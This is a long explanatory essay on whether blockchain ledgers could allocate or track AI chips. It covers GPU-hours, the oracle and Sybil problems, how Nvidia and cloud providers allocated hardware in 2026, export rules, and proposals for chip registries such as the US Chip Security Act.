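# Allocating scarce AI hardware through public ledgers: how it would work, what limits it and what has been tried

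## What a ledger would have to do to allocate hardware

Ledger-based allocation of AI hardware means using a shared record, usually a blockchain, to decide who may use the processors that run AI models. Today chip makers, cloud companies and governments decide this mostly through private contracts and export rules that outsiders cannot inspect. Some proposed ledgers would only list which chips exist and who holds them. Others would rent machines automatically to whoever pays, or have a program divide machine time among claimants under a published rule. These proposals all assume that allocation is harder to rig when the record is open to checking. How far that is true depends on what is being recorded, and computing hardware is difficult to record.

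### GPUs and chip-hours

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip, originally designed for video games, that does many simple calculations at the same time. AI developers adopted it because a neural network consists largely of multiplications and additions that can be done in parallel. People in the field often use the word for any chip that trains or runs AI models, and this looser sense is the useful one for questions of allocation.

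Developers need GPUs for training, in which a model's internal numbers change step by step as it processes examples, and for inference, the everyday use of the finished model. Training and inference have very different hardware needs, and so do large and small training jobs. According to *Decentralised Compute*, an essay from the crypto-industry publication Decentralised.co, training GPT-4 took 25,000 GPUs for three months, or roughly 54 million GPU-hours, while adapting a small existing model to a new task takes one GPU for at most twelve hours.

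An owner therefore rations time, counted in chip-hours. A coin on a blockchain is only a ledger entry, so changing the entry moves the coin, but a chip-hour is time on a physical machine and can't be stored or sent elsewhere. If nobody uses an H100 (a widely rented Nvidia GPU) at two in the morning, that hour is lost, like an empty seat on a departed aircraft, as the blogger Friedman points out in *Perps Don't Work for Compute Derivatives*. The renter sends a program and data to the machine and gets results back, while the chip stays where its power, cooling and cables are.

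Chip-hours are not interchangeable either. Kelly Littlepage, who runs a company building a futures market for compute (processing capacity), told Axios that compute fails every test of a commodity (*The push to create a futures market for AI compute*, 2026). Markets Media's *Compute becomes currency of the AI age* gives the example of an "H100 hour", which may come from either of two physical versions of the chip, on an interruptible or a reserved contract, from a large or a small cloud company, in America or Asia. The US derivatives regulator has asked the industry, among other things, whether the product underlying compute contracts is storable and whether units from different producers are equivalent without adjustment, according to the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher (2026).

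A ledger entry for "one GPU-hour" doesn't specify how much compute a renter will receive, even if it names the chip model. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the capacity on a chip's data sheet from the compute a renter receives. The two differ because of slow connections between chips, overheating, faults and other users, and because some owners overstate what they have. The paper's calibrated ratings differed from ratings projected from data sheets by 10.5% for one Nvidia model, about 31% for a Huawei chip and 74% for one from AMD. The calibration comes from a company metering its own network, so the exact figures deserve caution.

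### How a blockchain keeps a record

A ledger is a list of transactions. A bank keeps one for its customers, who trust the bank to keep it honestly. A blockchain spreads the job over many computers, called nodes, with no single owner. Yaga, Mell and colleagues (2018), in *Blockchain Technology Overview*, a primer for the US standards agency NIST, describe the usual sequence:

1. A user writes an entry, for instance a transfer of five coins from address A to address B, and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the user should hold. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key.
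2. Nodes check that the entry is well formed and that A has five coins to give.
3. One node bundles valid entries into a block. A consensus rule determines which node may do so.
4. The block carries a hash of the block before it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, and changing one character of the data produces a completely different fingerprint.

Editing an old entry breaks the link to every later block, and everyone with a copy can see the break. A blockchain makes tampering visible and expensive, but not impossible, and Yaga and colleagues object to the common claim that the record is unchangeable. In 2016, after a thief took $50 million through a flaw in a program on the Ethereum blockchain, most users agreed to switch to a new version of the chain that returned the money.

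On a permissionless blockchain, anyone can add entries and help maintain the chain. On a permissioned one, an authority or a consortium approves who maintains the chain and may also restrict who can read it. The consortium can expel members who misbehave, but it can also rewrite the record if its members agree.

Some blockchains also store programs, known as smart contracts. Every node that runs one must reach the same result, which goes into the ledger. A smart contract can hold a renter's payment and release it to the machine's owner once a set condition is met. The payment is often a token, a tradable unit issued on a blockchain. Wu (2026) observes in *Where AI meets blockchain* that one token on a compute network may serve as a means of payment, a reward for supplying machines and a speculative investment.

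Tokens can also serve as collateral. A participant locks up tokens as a deposit, and the contract takes them if misconduct is proven, a penalty called slashing. Suppose the deposit is worth *D*, the chance of detection is *p*, and cheating brings a gain *G* that the cheat keeps even if caught. Cheating then loses money on average only if *p* × *D* is larger than *G*, so even a large deposit may not deter it if detection is rare.

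Detection is harder still when nobody knows how many people are taking part. On a permissionless blockchain, a user can create as many addresses as they like almost for free. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many to collect more rewards, shares or votes. Bitcoin guards against this by tying the right to add blocks to computing work, so a user gains nothing by splitting one computer among a thousand addresses. Other chains tie it to the amount of currency a user has locked up. Both methods protect only the writing of blocks. They do not stop an owner from listing one GPU under forty names to collect forty rewards. The compute marketplace io.net lists 327,000 registered devices, of which Wu counts roughly 2,000 to 7,000 as active on a typical day. Fake sign-ups from 2024 account for part of the gap, as do old registrations and ordinary idleness.

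### Recording, verifying, deciding, enforcing

Allocating hardware through a ledger involves four tasks: recording who holds which machines, verifying that the record is accurate, deciding who gets what, and enforcing the decision. People discussing blockchain tend not to distinguish these tasks, although the technology is good at some of them and nearly useless for others.

A blockchain can record which key signed which statement, and in what order, and let anyone read the history. That record is enough to establish which key controls a coin, but a record about a GPU is only a claim made by the holder of some private key. Yaga and colleagues stress that a blockchain has no built-in way to link a key to a real person or company, so the link has to come from elsewhere.

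A ledger can also be used to decide who gets the hardware, provided that people can write the rule as a program and that its inputs are already in the ledger. The rule could favor the highest bid or the earliest request, hold a lottery, or give each laboratory a fixed quota. If the hardware is meant to go to the most valuable research, a committee would have to judge which research that is, and the smart contract could then do little more than count the committee's votes.

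A ledger cannot observe the physical world, so verification depends on somebody's report of it. This is known as the oracle problem. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains that all nodes must compute the same result. If each one queried a website or a data centre separately, the answers could differ from one moment to the next and the nodes would fail to agree. An outside party, the oracle, therefore has to write the fact into the ledger first. According to *Formalizing Oracle Trust Models for blockchain-based business applications* (2022), this information bypasses the consensus procedure that makes the rest of the record credible. If an oracle reports 64 working GPUs, the nodes agree only that it made that report. The number may still be wrong, either because the oracle is dishonest or because its source is bad.

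Adding more reports helps only up to a point. *Farewell to Westphalia* (2025) gives the example of a contract for orange juice, where one can add the factory's shipping data to the ledger, but then someone has to vouch for that data. People also adopt blockchains largely to avoid depending on a central intermediary, and *The Benefits of Deploying Smart Contracts on Trusted Third Parties* (2020) points out that an oracle is one. In 2022, manipulated oracles cost blockchain-based financial services more than $400 million in 41 attacks. A GPU behind a locked door is probably harder for strangers to cross-check than most financial data. Technical tests and attestation (a signed statement by a chip about its own identity and software) can narrow the problem, but they require trusting the tester or the chip maker instead.

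A smart contract can withhold a payment or take a deposit, because both exist on the ledger, but it cannot make an owner give a researcher access to a machine. Yaga and colleagues write that a blockchain network "cannot enforce a user code of conduct". Even payments and deposits need outside help whenever the parties disagree about what happened. *A Penalty-Aware, Blockchain-based Cloud Monitoring System* (2026) describes an escrow arrangement in which a trusted third party settles such disputes by deciding whether the money goes to the seller or back to the buyer. Any other enforcement depends on courts, regulators and whoever physically controls the machines.

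### A promise of 64 GPUs

Suppose the owner of 64 H100 GPUs promises on a ledger to give university researchers a quarter of the GPUs' hours free for one year. If the GPUs run continuously, they provide 560,640 GPU-hours a year, of which the researchers get 140,160. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a mid-October 2026 rent of $2.74 per GPU-hour in actual transactions, which makes the gift worth about $384,000. At the median advertised price of $3.53, it is worth about $495,000.

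The promise of a quarter of the cluster's GPU hours could mean 16 GPUs around the clock or all 64 for six hours every night. A group with a long job on a few chips needs the first arrangement, while a group whose model fits only on the whole cluster needs the second. Somebody has to choose between them before a program can apply the rule.

Problems may begin when an owner registers hardware, because an entry can have valid signatures even if the GPUs don't exist or aren't available. An owner with 48 GPUs may register 64 and collect credit or token rewards for the 16 that don't exist. Or all 64 may exist, but the owner has pledged the same hours to someone else on another ledger.

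Even if an inspector has counted the machines and found 64, researchers may still get overheated chips running below speed, chips that a paying customer is using at the same time, or a cheaper model presented as an H100. The ledger still records the promised hours as delivered, and a researcher whose job runs slowly may well blame her own code. Li and colleagues argue that self-reported capacity becomes less credible as a network becomes more open, and propose spot checks frequent enough to make overstating capacity unprofitable on average.

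A contract can follow its rule exactly and still give the hours to the wrong people. Suppose it divides the hours equally among approved researchers. A university has to vouch for the names, which makes the university an oracle. If one laboratory gets twelve addresses onto the list, it receives twelve shares, and a doctoral student can pass her access to a start-up.

An owner could also report the researchers' machines as down for maintenance and rent them out privately to a higher bidder. The temptation would grow if H100 rents rose like those of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which doubled between February and May 2026, according to Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market*. A deposit that the owner forfeits if caught would help, if it is large enough. At the October transaction price, the promised hours bring in about $32,000 a month on the open market. If a monthly check catches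 a diversion half the time, the deposit has to exceed $64,000 for cheating to lose money on average. With one check a year and the same odds, it has to exceed $768,000, which is a lot to require from an owner who is donating the hours.

Escrow has its own weakness because it relies on the recipient to complain. An owner who gets a friend onto the list of researchers can sell the hours to a paying customer while the friend confirms that they were delivered. The arbiter doesn't step in because neither party reports a dispute.

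### An open market or public control

Quietly selling the hours is a failure only because the owner had promised them to researchers. In an ordinary market, machines are supposed to go to the highest bidder. Much of the writing on this subject doesn't distinguish these cases, often using the word "access" for both.

An open market is meant to let anyone buy or sell compute on known terms. An essay by Decentralised.co argues that newcomers could join without the identity and credit checks that cloud companies require, and that a contract fixed in code would protect them from sudden price rises. It cites developers whose providers raised prices by more than 600% after the developers published their revenue. *Commodification of Compute* (2024), a proposal by the developers of a blockchain-based exchange, goes further and promises "equitable access to computing power". The spot sales, futures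 and options on offer may lower costs and let a start-up lock in a price, but they do not reserve any compute for a university that cannot pay that price.

Public control means that an accountable body decides who may receive hardware, or who gets it first. It might favour universities, set aside hours for small firms or exclude certain buyers. The body needs to know who the recipients are, and it has to restrict resale, since otherwise subsidised hours will end up with the highest bidder. Anonymous entry and free resale work well in an open market but would defeat such a scheme. It is best suited to a permissioned ledger, whose members are identified and can be taken to court.

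Governments sometimes try to widen access to hardware by improving financial markets. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, as summarised in Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Great Question. Let's Break It Down* (2026), recommends improving the financial market for compute to ensure access for start-ups and academics. The exchange operator CME has planned futures that each cover a month's rent of one GPU. These settle in cash, so a laboratory that buys one is protected against rising rents but still has to find a machine. The contracts would miss their planned launch in early October 2026 because they lacked regulatory approval, according to The Information's *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*.

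The aim also affects how much a blockchain adds. Strangers trading across borders may have no intermediary they all trust, and a shared ledger can do part of an intermediary's job. Where a ministry or a group of universities already checks the machines, approves the recipients and punishes breaches, it could keep the list in an ordinary database. A blockchain would then add only a way for outsiders to check whether that body had followed its own rule, and only if the body let them read the entries.

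## Who decides today where AI chips go

Several companies and at least one government decide who may use a GPU before anyone can list it on a public ledger, sometimes under contracts signed years before the factory makes the chip. A ledger that comes after these decisions can allocate only what the contracts leave over. In 2026, this leftover supply grew from almost nothing to something like a surplus within a few months.

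### From wafer to server

Nvidia, which sells most of the GPUs used for AI, designs its chips but owns no chip factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, prints the circuits on silicon wafers and has to divide its production lines between Nvidia and other customers such as Apple and AMD. The processor also needs stacks of very fast memory, which Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron supply. TSMC does much of the advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory in one unit, and specialist firms such as Amkor and SPIL do some too. The finished unit sits on a substrate, a small board that carries power and signals to the rest of the machine. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn then build the servers. A shortage at any one stage limits the number of finished GPUs, even if the other stages have spare capacity.

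In August 2026, memory was the tightest stage of the supply chain. Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion, up 106% from a year earlier, and expected to grow by about 70% in the following year. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said customers' forecasts implied a doubling and suppliers could not keep up. Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, put the shortfall at more than $100 billion of equipment. Analysts expected Nvidia to take in about $411 billion in its current financial year, so 70% growth would bring the next year's revenue to roughly $700 billion and a doubling would bring it to $822 billion, which is consistent with that estimate. But the larger figure depends on what customers say they will want, and buyers who expect rationing have a reason to ask for more than they need.

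Nvidia secures scarce parts through prepayments, which it makes before delivery. The supplier uses the money to build a production line and then owes Nvidia the line's output. Nvidia's agreements with Amkor from July and October 2026 work this way. They are worth nearly $3 billion and support packaging plants in Arizona and South Korea, according to a company press release that TechPowerUp published as *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners to Support AI Infrastructure Buildout*. According to the same release, the substrate maker Kinsus will expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia more than 3.5-fold by the third quarter of 2028, and SPIL will use billions of dollars from Nvidia to add packaging lines for the company by mid-2029. Deals with six suppliers in October reserved capacity at nearly every stage of production, Uko reported in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator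 supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (2026).

Nvidia's total supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing of 17 November. The new total is more than three times Nvidia's revenue for the quarter. Some of the new factories would probably not exist without these commitments, but Nvidia may still have booked much of the packaging capacity by the time a rival chip designer looks for it in 2028.

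### Nvidia's choice of customers

When Nvidia cannot fill every order, it chooses among its customers, and it publishes no rule for doing so. Jensen Huang, its founder and chief executive, has always kept "a close eye" on how the chips are shared among cloud companies, according to *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*, a late November 2026 newsletter from The Information. But Kress was interim chief executive when Nvidia reported its results on 17 November, and the company did not reinstate Huang until 23 November. Outsiders cannot tell whether any customer's place in the queue changed between those dates.

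Nvidia's accounts show roughly who buys its chips. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia earned $107.6 billion from data centres. Hyperscalers, the few companies with the largest clouds, accounted for $60.1 billion of this. The other $47.5 billion came from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses, and had grown by 195% in a year. These figures imply that the smaller customers' share rose from about 31% to 44%, which seems inconsistent with the idea that Nvidia simply serves the biggest buyers first. However, the accounts don't show who uses the chips. The second group includes "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, and a neocloud may rent all its machines to one of the large AI laboratories.

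Martin also says Nvidia increasingly uses its financial strength to turn demand into sales, especially with AI laboratories. An ordinary company may therefore be waiting behind a customer whose purchase Nvidia helped to finance. In September 2026 a director at a large equipment reseller told Martin that business customers might wait eight to twelve months for their systems. But another reseller said that Dell and MSI quoted 12 to 16 weeks for a project, while Supermicro, which had bought stock at its own risk, could deliver some models in about two weeks.

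### Contracts that come before the market

The cloud company that buys the chips then decides who can rent them. For most of 2026, almost all new capacity went into contracts of up to five years, according to data from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis in *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The large laboratories and hyperscalers, which could raise money more easily, took this capacity first. Leasing for terms under three years nearly stopped, and the few deals left gave a distorted picture of prices.

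Minimum contract lengths exclude many users. For example, a research group that needs 64 GPUs for six weeks can't sign a five-year contract. Long contracts often include take-or-pay terms, under which the customer owes the rent whether or not it uses the machines. Some providers also want part of the money in advance, so a customer needs cash as well as a good reputation.

Suppose a laboratory rents 1,000 GPUs for five years at $4 an hour each on take-or-pay terms. It owes about $35 million a year, or $175 million in total, even if its training runs stop. The cloud company can use this contract to borrow the money for the chips from a bank, which mainly cares whether the laboratory will still be paying in the fourth year. If a university offers $5 an hour for three months, the cloud company has good reason to turn it down, because it would need nineteen more customers like it to fill the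 five years. The cloud company signs with the laboratory and then orders the chips from Nvidia, so they are already allocated when they leave the factory.

Take-or-pay terms also explain why some buyers rent out machines they have reserved. If the laboratory uses only 60% of its hours, each hour it uses effectively costs $6.67. It has to pay for the other 40% anyway, so renting those hours out for even $2 each would recover about $7 million a year. On 3 December 2026, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that brokers saw AI start-ups quietly doing this. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026), which retells the same story, says one of the sellers is a well-known start-up that earns tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business. The brokers did not name the company, and they stand to gain from publicity for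 resale, so it is difficult to say how common the practice is.

Some of the largest tenants have much more freedom. SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, builds AI data centres, develops the Grok models and rents GPUs to Anthropic, Google and others. Either side can end these contracts with 90 days' notice, according to Parekh's blog post *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (30 November 2026).

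### Electricity and export rules

Large data centres need so much electricity that the industry often measures computing capacity in megawatts. If each GPU needs about two kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, a 600-megawatt site can power about 300,000 of them. Utilities and grid operators therefore influence who gets compute when they decide which site to connect first. Musk recently sought GB300s, one of Nvidia's top current systems, to run Grok, and 凤凰网 reports that he would consider only machines that were already powered up and online.

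Governments can also forbid a transaction. The US Commerce Department decides through export licences which foreign buyers may receive advanced chips. A Chinese company that cannot buy a GPU may still be able to rent one in Malaysia and use it over the internet. Nvidia and the US government both took action against such rentals in November 2026.

Nvidia was telling partner clouds to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms, according to a Financial Times report relayed on 3 November in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia gave this guidance verbally and only for new contracts, according to *Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (Radar Digital, 2026), and it was unclear whether partners had to follow it. On 26 November, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026)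 relayed a CNBC report that, following a new US rule, sellers of Nvidia chips would no longer supply neoclouds that gave any capacity to Chinese firms. A cloud company with 40% Chinese business would then have risked losing its supply, despite being within Nvidia's earlier limit.

The same restrictions make chips scarcer for some buyers and easier to find for others. According to SemiAnalysis, the new US rule has left about 300 megawatts of capacity, previously leased to overseas customers, needing new tenants. At two kilowatts per GPU, as above, that is around 150,000 GPUs. Meanwhile, Downing reported on 9 November in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026) that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had climbed to $2.8 million.

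### A shortage and a surplus in the same autumn

In late August 2026, Huang told analysts that Nvidia needed "a lot more" supply. Three months later, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". According to Parekh, SpaceX cut its rent for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from $15–$15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–$12, and Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips. SpaceX now offers those H200s for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, against a going rate of $6.53. Parekh also cites an index of actual rental deals from the company Ornn, which had fallen 24% for the B300 since mid-October, and 16% for the H200 and about 9% for the B200 since early November.

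These reports are not fully independent, because several rely on SemiAnalysis. Parekh's account of SpaceX and the Taiwanese newspaper article *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (自由時報, 2026) both trace back to a SemiAnalysis report for clients. SemiAnalysis also supplied the figure, reported on 6 December, that contract prices for the B300 and GB300 fell by 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most of the contracts it follows. The Ornn index, a separate measure, also shows prices falling. The price levels are less certain than the fall, since by another measure the H100, a close relative of the H200, was renting for only $2.74 in mid-October.

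GPU rents can fall while Nvidia still can't fill its orders, because Nvidia's customers are waiting for new systems such as Vera Rubin, which first shipped in volume in the quarter to October, while many of the machines for rent are older or in small clusters. According to Musk, rents are falling for clusters of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer and rising for some large, tightly connected ones. SpaceX's own average is rising, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk has an interest in denying a slump because SpaceX rents out GPUs, but the company's behaviour fits his account. It cut the rent on small clusters and then tried to rent GB300s, so that it could use its own large data centre, Colossus 2, only for training. Because of network limits, a laboratory that needs 50,000 connected GPUs generally can't use ten separate clusters of 5,000 instead.

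A customer who orders during a shortage may not receive the systems until most of a year later. If its plans have changed by then, a take-or-pay contract still requires it to pay for the computing hours, so it has spare hours to sell. Tenants who expect supply to grow have a reason to wait before signing. In June JPMorgan estimated that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. This count includes Google's chips as well as Nvidia's, so Nvidia's could remain scarce even while the total supply of compute grows quickly.

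Even after dropping in November, B200 rents were 48% higher than in late August, by Parekh's figures. SpaceX cut its price for small renters to about what Anthropic and Google were already paying, which removed the premium on small orders.

As of early December 2026, the newest systems and the largest clusters are still scarce, while small clusters and older chips are easier to get than they were in the summer. The market for shorter leases is also coming back. SemiAnalysis reports that a buyer can now reserve as many as 20,000 GB300s from February 2027 and negotiate the price. A programme between Nvidia and several smaller cloud providers is bringing more than 600 megawatts online, mostly for leases of one to three years, and SpaceX is building up to three gigawatts without waiting for tenants to commit. If demand jumps again, the large laboratories could reserve this capacity too.

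### The complaint about access

People who want to move allocation onto public ledgers object that access to hardware now depends on size, credit and relationships. The events of 2026 support them on all three. Small renters at SpaceX paid $15 or more for a GPU-hour that cost Anthropic and Google roughly $10 to $12. For a start-up with 64 GPUs, paying $15 instead of $11 adds about $2.2 million a year. Small orders cost more to serve, but SpaceX dropped the premium as soon as it needed tenants, so most of it was probably due to small renters having no alternative. Only buyers with strong enough credit could sign the five-year contracts, and relationships matter wherever a vendor fills orders at its own discretion and helps to finance some of its buyers.

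These advantages may also reinforce each other. A laboratory with plenty of chips can train a better model and attract investors, whose money helps it sign the next long-term contract. A competitor with an equally good idea but no credit record may never get to test it at scale.

Small customers pay more for AI chips, as they do in many trades, and they also cannot find out whether they are being treated fairly. A start-up waiting ten months for its systems cannot tell whether memory is really the cause, or whether a competitor ordered later and received its chips sooner. The 51% rule could decide whether a cloud company in Asia stays in business, yet partners heard about it by word of mouth and the public learned of it only through a newspaper. A regulator could demand the documents in such a case, but there may be none.

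Nvidia and the cloud companies can reasonably defend long contracts, because banks won't fund data centres and suppliers won't build factories until somebody promises years of payments. They can also defend some secrecy, because competitors could use the size of a laboratory's order to work out how large a model it plans to train. Neither argument justifies ranking orders by an unwritten rule. Nvidia could publish its rule for ranking orders without revealing anybody's order, and an auditor could check that the company followed it. I know of no technical obstacle to this, and it would not require a blockchain.

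### What a ledger could change at the end of the chain

A public ledger could be added beneath these contracts, where cloud companies and their tenants could offer their unused hours. It seems best suited to the resale market, where brokers currently match buyers and sellers in private and a start-up that pays $15 may not know that others pay $11. If the ledger recorded real transactions, small renters could see the going rate and use it to bargain. They could also rent 64 GPUs for six weeks from a tenant whose training run has paused, which a five-year contract would not allow. Part of this is possible without a blockchain, as Ornn's index already reports prices from actual deals.

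The quantity on offer is a more serious limit. A new data centre with 100,000 GPUs might have 95,000 under long contracts. When compute is scarce, the tenants use all of theirs and the ledger can offer at most 5,000. If demand weakens and the tenants leave a tenth of their GPUs idle, it can offer 14,500. A downstream ledger therefore has the fewest chips to allocate during a shortage, when fair allocation matters most. For much of 2026 it would have had very little to offer, and in December mainly the small clusters and older chips that renters could already find elsewhere.

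Owners could not offer even these hours to everyone. A tenant whose contract forbids subletting needs the cloud company's permission. Since late November, a neocloud that unknowingly rents to a Chinese firm also risks losing its supply of Nvidia chips, so it has to know who its renters are. This makes anonymous access, which attracts some users to open marketplaces, impossible or at least very risky for a provider that hopes to buy more GPUs.

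Such a ledger also would not produce more memory, free the packaging lines that Nvidia has reserved, connect a data centre to the grid or move a start-up forward in Nvidia's queue. To make these allocation decisions visible, the record would have to begin much earlier, with the manufacturer entering each chip and each buyer reporting where it went. Nvidia has little commercial reason to disclose its orders, so a law would probably have to require such a record, as some proposals for tracking chips envisage.

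## Proposals for a registry of AI chips

A chip registry is a record of which AI chips exist, who holds them and where they are. Many countries keep similar records for cars and aircraft. Proposals for chip registries generally rely on a law or treaty that would compel companies to report. The US Congress is close to passing such a law, which would allow but not require the Commerce Department to keep a registry of exported chips.

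### The life of an entry

Every entry in the registry depends on somebody's report. A false report is easiest to catch when another party with different interests keeps its own record of the same event. Many parties handle a GPU between the factory and the scrapyard, but fewer keep track of it as it ages.

The designer, usually Nvidia, would open the entry with a serial number once a finished chip passes its tests. If Nvidia under-reported its output, its count would not match its suppliers' records. For example, if a GPU model carries eight stacks of memory and the memory makers have delivered eight million stacks for it, a report of 900,000 GPUs leaves enough memory for another 100,000. Some of the gap may be scrap or unused stock, so an auditor would also want TSMC's production counts. The serial number also has to stay with the chip. Anyone can swap a printed label, but it is much harder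 to move a secret key that is stored inside the chip and used to sign statements about the chip's identity.

Nvidia would also report the first sale, and the buyer would confirm it. Invoices, customs declarations and tax records could expose an invented sale. But the first buyer is often a server manufacturer or a reseller, so the entry may need several transfers before it names the company that runs the chip. Genuine paperwork doesn't show where the chip goes next. US prosecutors are examining whether Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer based in Singapore, took part in smuggling Nvidia products to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. If the suspicion is correct, a registry could have recorded every sale to Megaspeed accurately without revealing the smuggling.

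Resale is harder to track because the seller and the buyer may both prefer not to report it, especially when a rack of B300s costs $2.8 million on the black market. Lenders provide one check, since cloud companies often borrow against their GPUs and the bank wants to know that its collateral is still there. The manufacturer can also check a new owner's name against the registry when they ask for repairs. A government could strengthen these checks by making legal title depend on the registry entry, which would lead honest buyers to insist on reporting the sale but wouldn't deter people who knowingly buy smuggled chips.

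A rental changes a chip's user but not its owner or location. The cloud company would report the rental, and an auditor could check the report against the company's billing records and the renter's payments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 technical mechanisms for overseeing AI chips and rates the use of billing records as possible today, because cloud companies already collect them for their own purposes. However, each company sees only its own customers, and a renter can split an order among several clouds. The registry could also become too large. A million GPUs with three renters a day would produce more than a billion entries a year, so a practical registry would probably cover only large or long rentals.

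When an owner moves chips to another site, the registry depends on the owner to report the new address. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors could visit the old site, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Monitoring the site's electricity use would be cheaper. At two kilowatts per GPU, removing 5,000 GPUs reduces consumption by ten megawatts. But Ansari notes that power use alone doesn't distinguish AI training from other computing, such as climate simulation. An owner could also hide the move by filling the empty racks with other machines.

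The last report records a chip's destruction, and owners have a reason to falsify it. An owner could declare 500 old GPUs scrapped and then sell them, and no one would look for them. A recycler's certificate helps if the recycler is honest. A stricter rule would require the owner to return the GPUs to the manufacturer or destroy them in front of an inspector, but that may be too expensive for chips near the end of their useful life.

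A registrar could check all these reports together by comparing the number of chips ever made with the number in use, in storage and destroyed, but the totals would never match exactly. JPMorgan's forecast implies that manufacturers will ship about 40 million new AI chips in 2026 and 2027 combined. If clerks get one entry in a thousand wrong, 40,000 chips will have a false entry, which is more than the 25,000 GPUs that trained GPT-4. The registrar could not tell from the records alone whether a mismatch came from a smuggled cluster or from clerical errors.

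### From overview to treaty

Proposals for a registry differ mainly in their assumptions about who might cheat and how much effort a cheat would make. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) includes an international registry of chip transfers among several ways for governments to see who can build advanced AI. The paper argues that chips are easier to oversee than data or algorithms because they are physical objects made by only a few companies, and large clusters of them are conspicuous. Sastry, Heim and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of the paper's ideas are desirable, and they present the registry as an option to study. They also propose excluding small-scale computing from any such scheme, so the owner of a single gaming card would not have to fill in forms.

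Scher and Thiergart consider much more determined cheats. They ask how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI when either might spend heavily on evading it. They propose first locating the existing chips, through declarations and inspections or by watching the factories, and then keeping those chips under observation. This also addresses the problem of chips sold before a registry opens, although a government that hides a warehouse of chips at the outset could keep it hidden.

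The proposals recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. A hidden data centre may be difficult to find, and developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so several modest buildings could do the work of a large one. Chips are easier to track because they come from a narrow supply chain. This argument is convincing for new chips as long as a few factories make nearly all of them. It becomes weaker if China builds a large supply chain of its own, because inspectors would then need access to Chinese factories as well.

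In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) make a registry part of a more ambitious plan, a "Compute Pause Button" that would let governments stop any training run above a set amount of computation. The registry would work alongside controls on key materials, a chain of custody for each chip, identity checks on buyers, government limits on production and exports, and hardware that restricts large runs. It would supply evidence of a breach, and the authorities would respond with fines or by seizing the chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of these mechanisms are not ready, particularly those that require changes to hardware. They took most of the mechanisms from Scher and Thiergart, so the two papers are not independent support for the idea.

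Ansari finds that the technical mechanisms states would most need to check each other are also the least developed, a problem for all treaty plans. European rules on AI training rely on figures that companies report about themselves, as did the former American rules. Export controls have a similar gap, because they do not by themselves show who is using a chip after the sale or whether it has passed through a third country. Ansari argues for equipment that reveals tampering afterwards, since nobody can make a chip completely secure against a state. While engineers work on such equipment, a registry could start with invoices and inspections, which would probably be enough to catch a careless reseller but not a government.

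### The US Chip Security Act

The proposal closest to becoming law aims more narrowly to stop smugglers from taking American AI chips to China and other restricted destinations. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. It would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that every advanced AI chip be fitted before export with a way to verify its location. Licence holders would have to tell the department if they learned that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to another user or showed signs of tampering. The department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end-user.

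The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to none, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding the measure to the annual defence bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). This text is more flexible than the original. Commerce would have one year to issue its final rule, and the rule would have to make it possible to verify whether a chip has gone illegally to a forbidden country. It could do so through any of the following methods, or another that Commerce finds convincing:

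- periodic inspections at the approved site
- regular statements from a trusted company, normally an American one, that it can account for all its chips and controls their operation, repair and disposal
- an exchange of signals between the chip and a server at a known place, which indicates roughly where the chip is

The June amendment keeps the provision on records and would let Commerce require information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing an exported chip, not just from licence holders as in the original bill. That would give the department several of the independent records a registry needs, including some from the factory. But the amendment provides only that Commerce "may" keep the record. It also doesn't define "end-user", so the department would have to decide whether a Malaysian cloud company or the Chinese firm renting its GPUs counts as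 the user.

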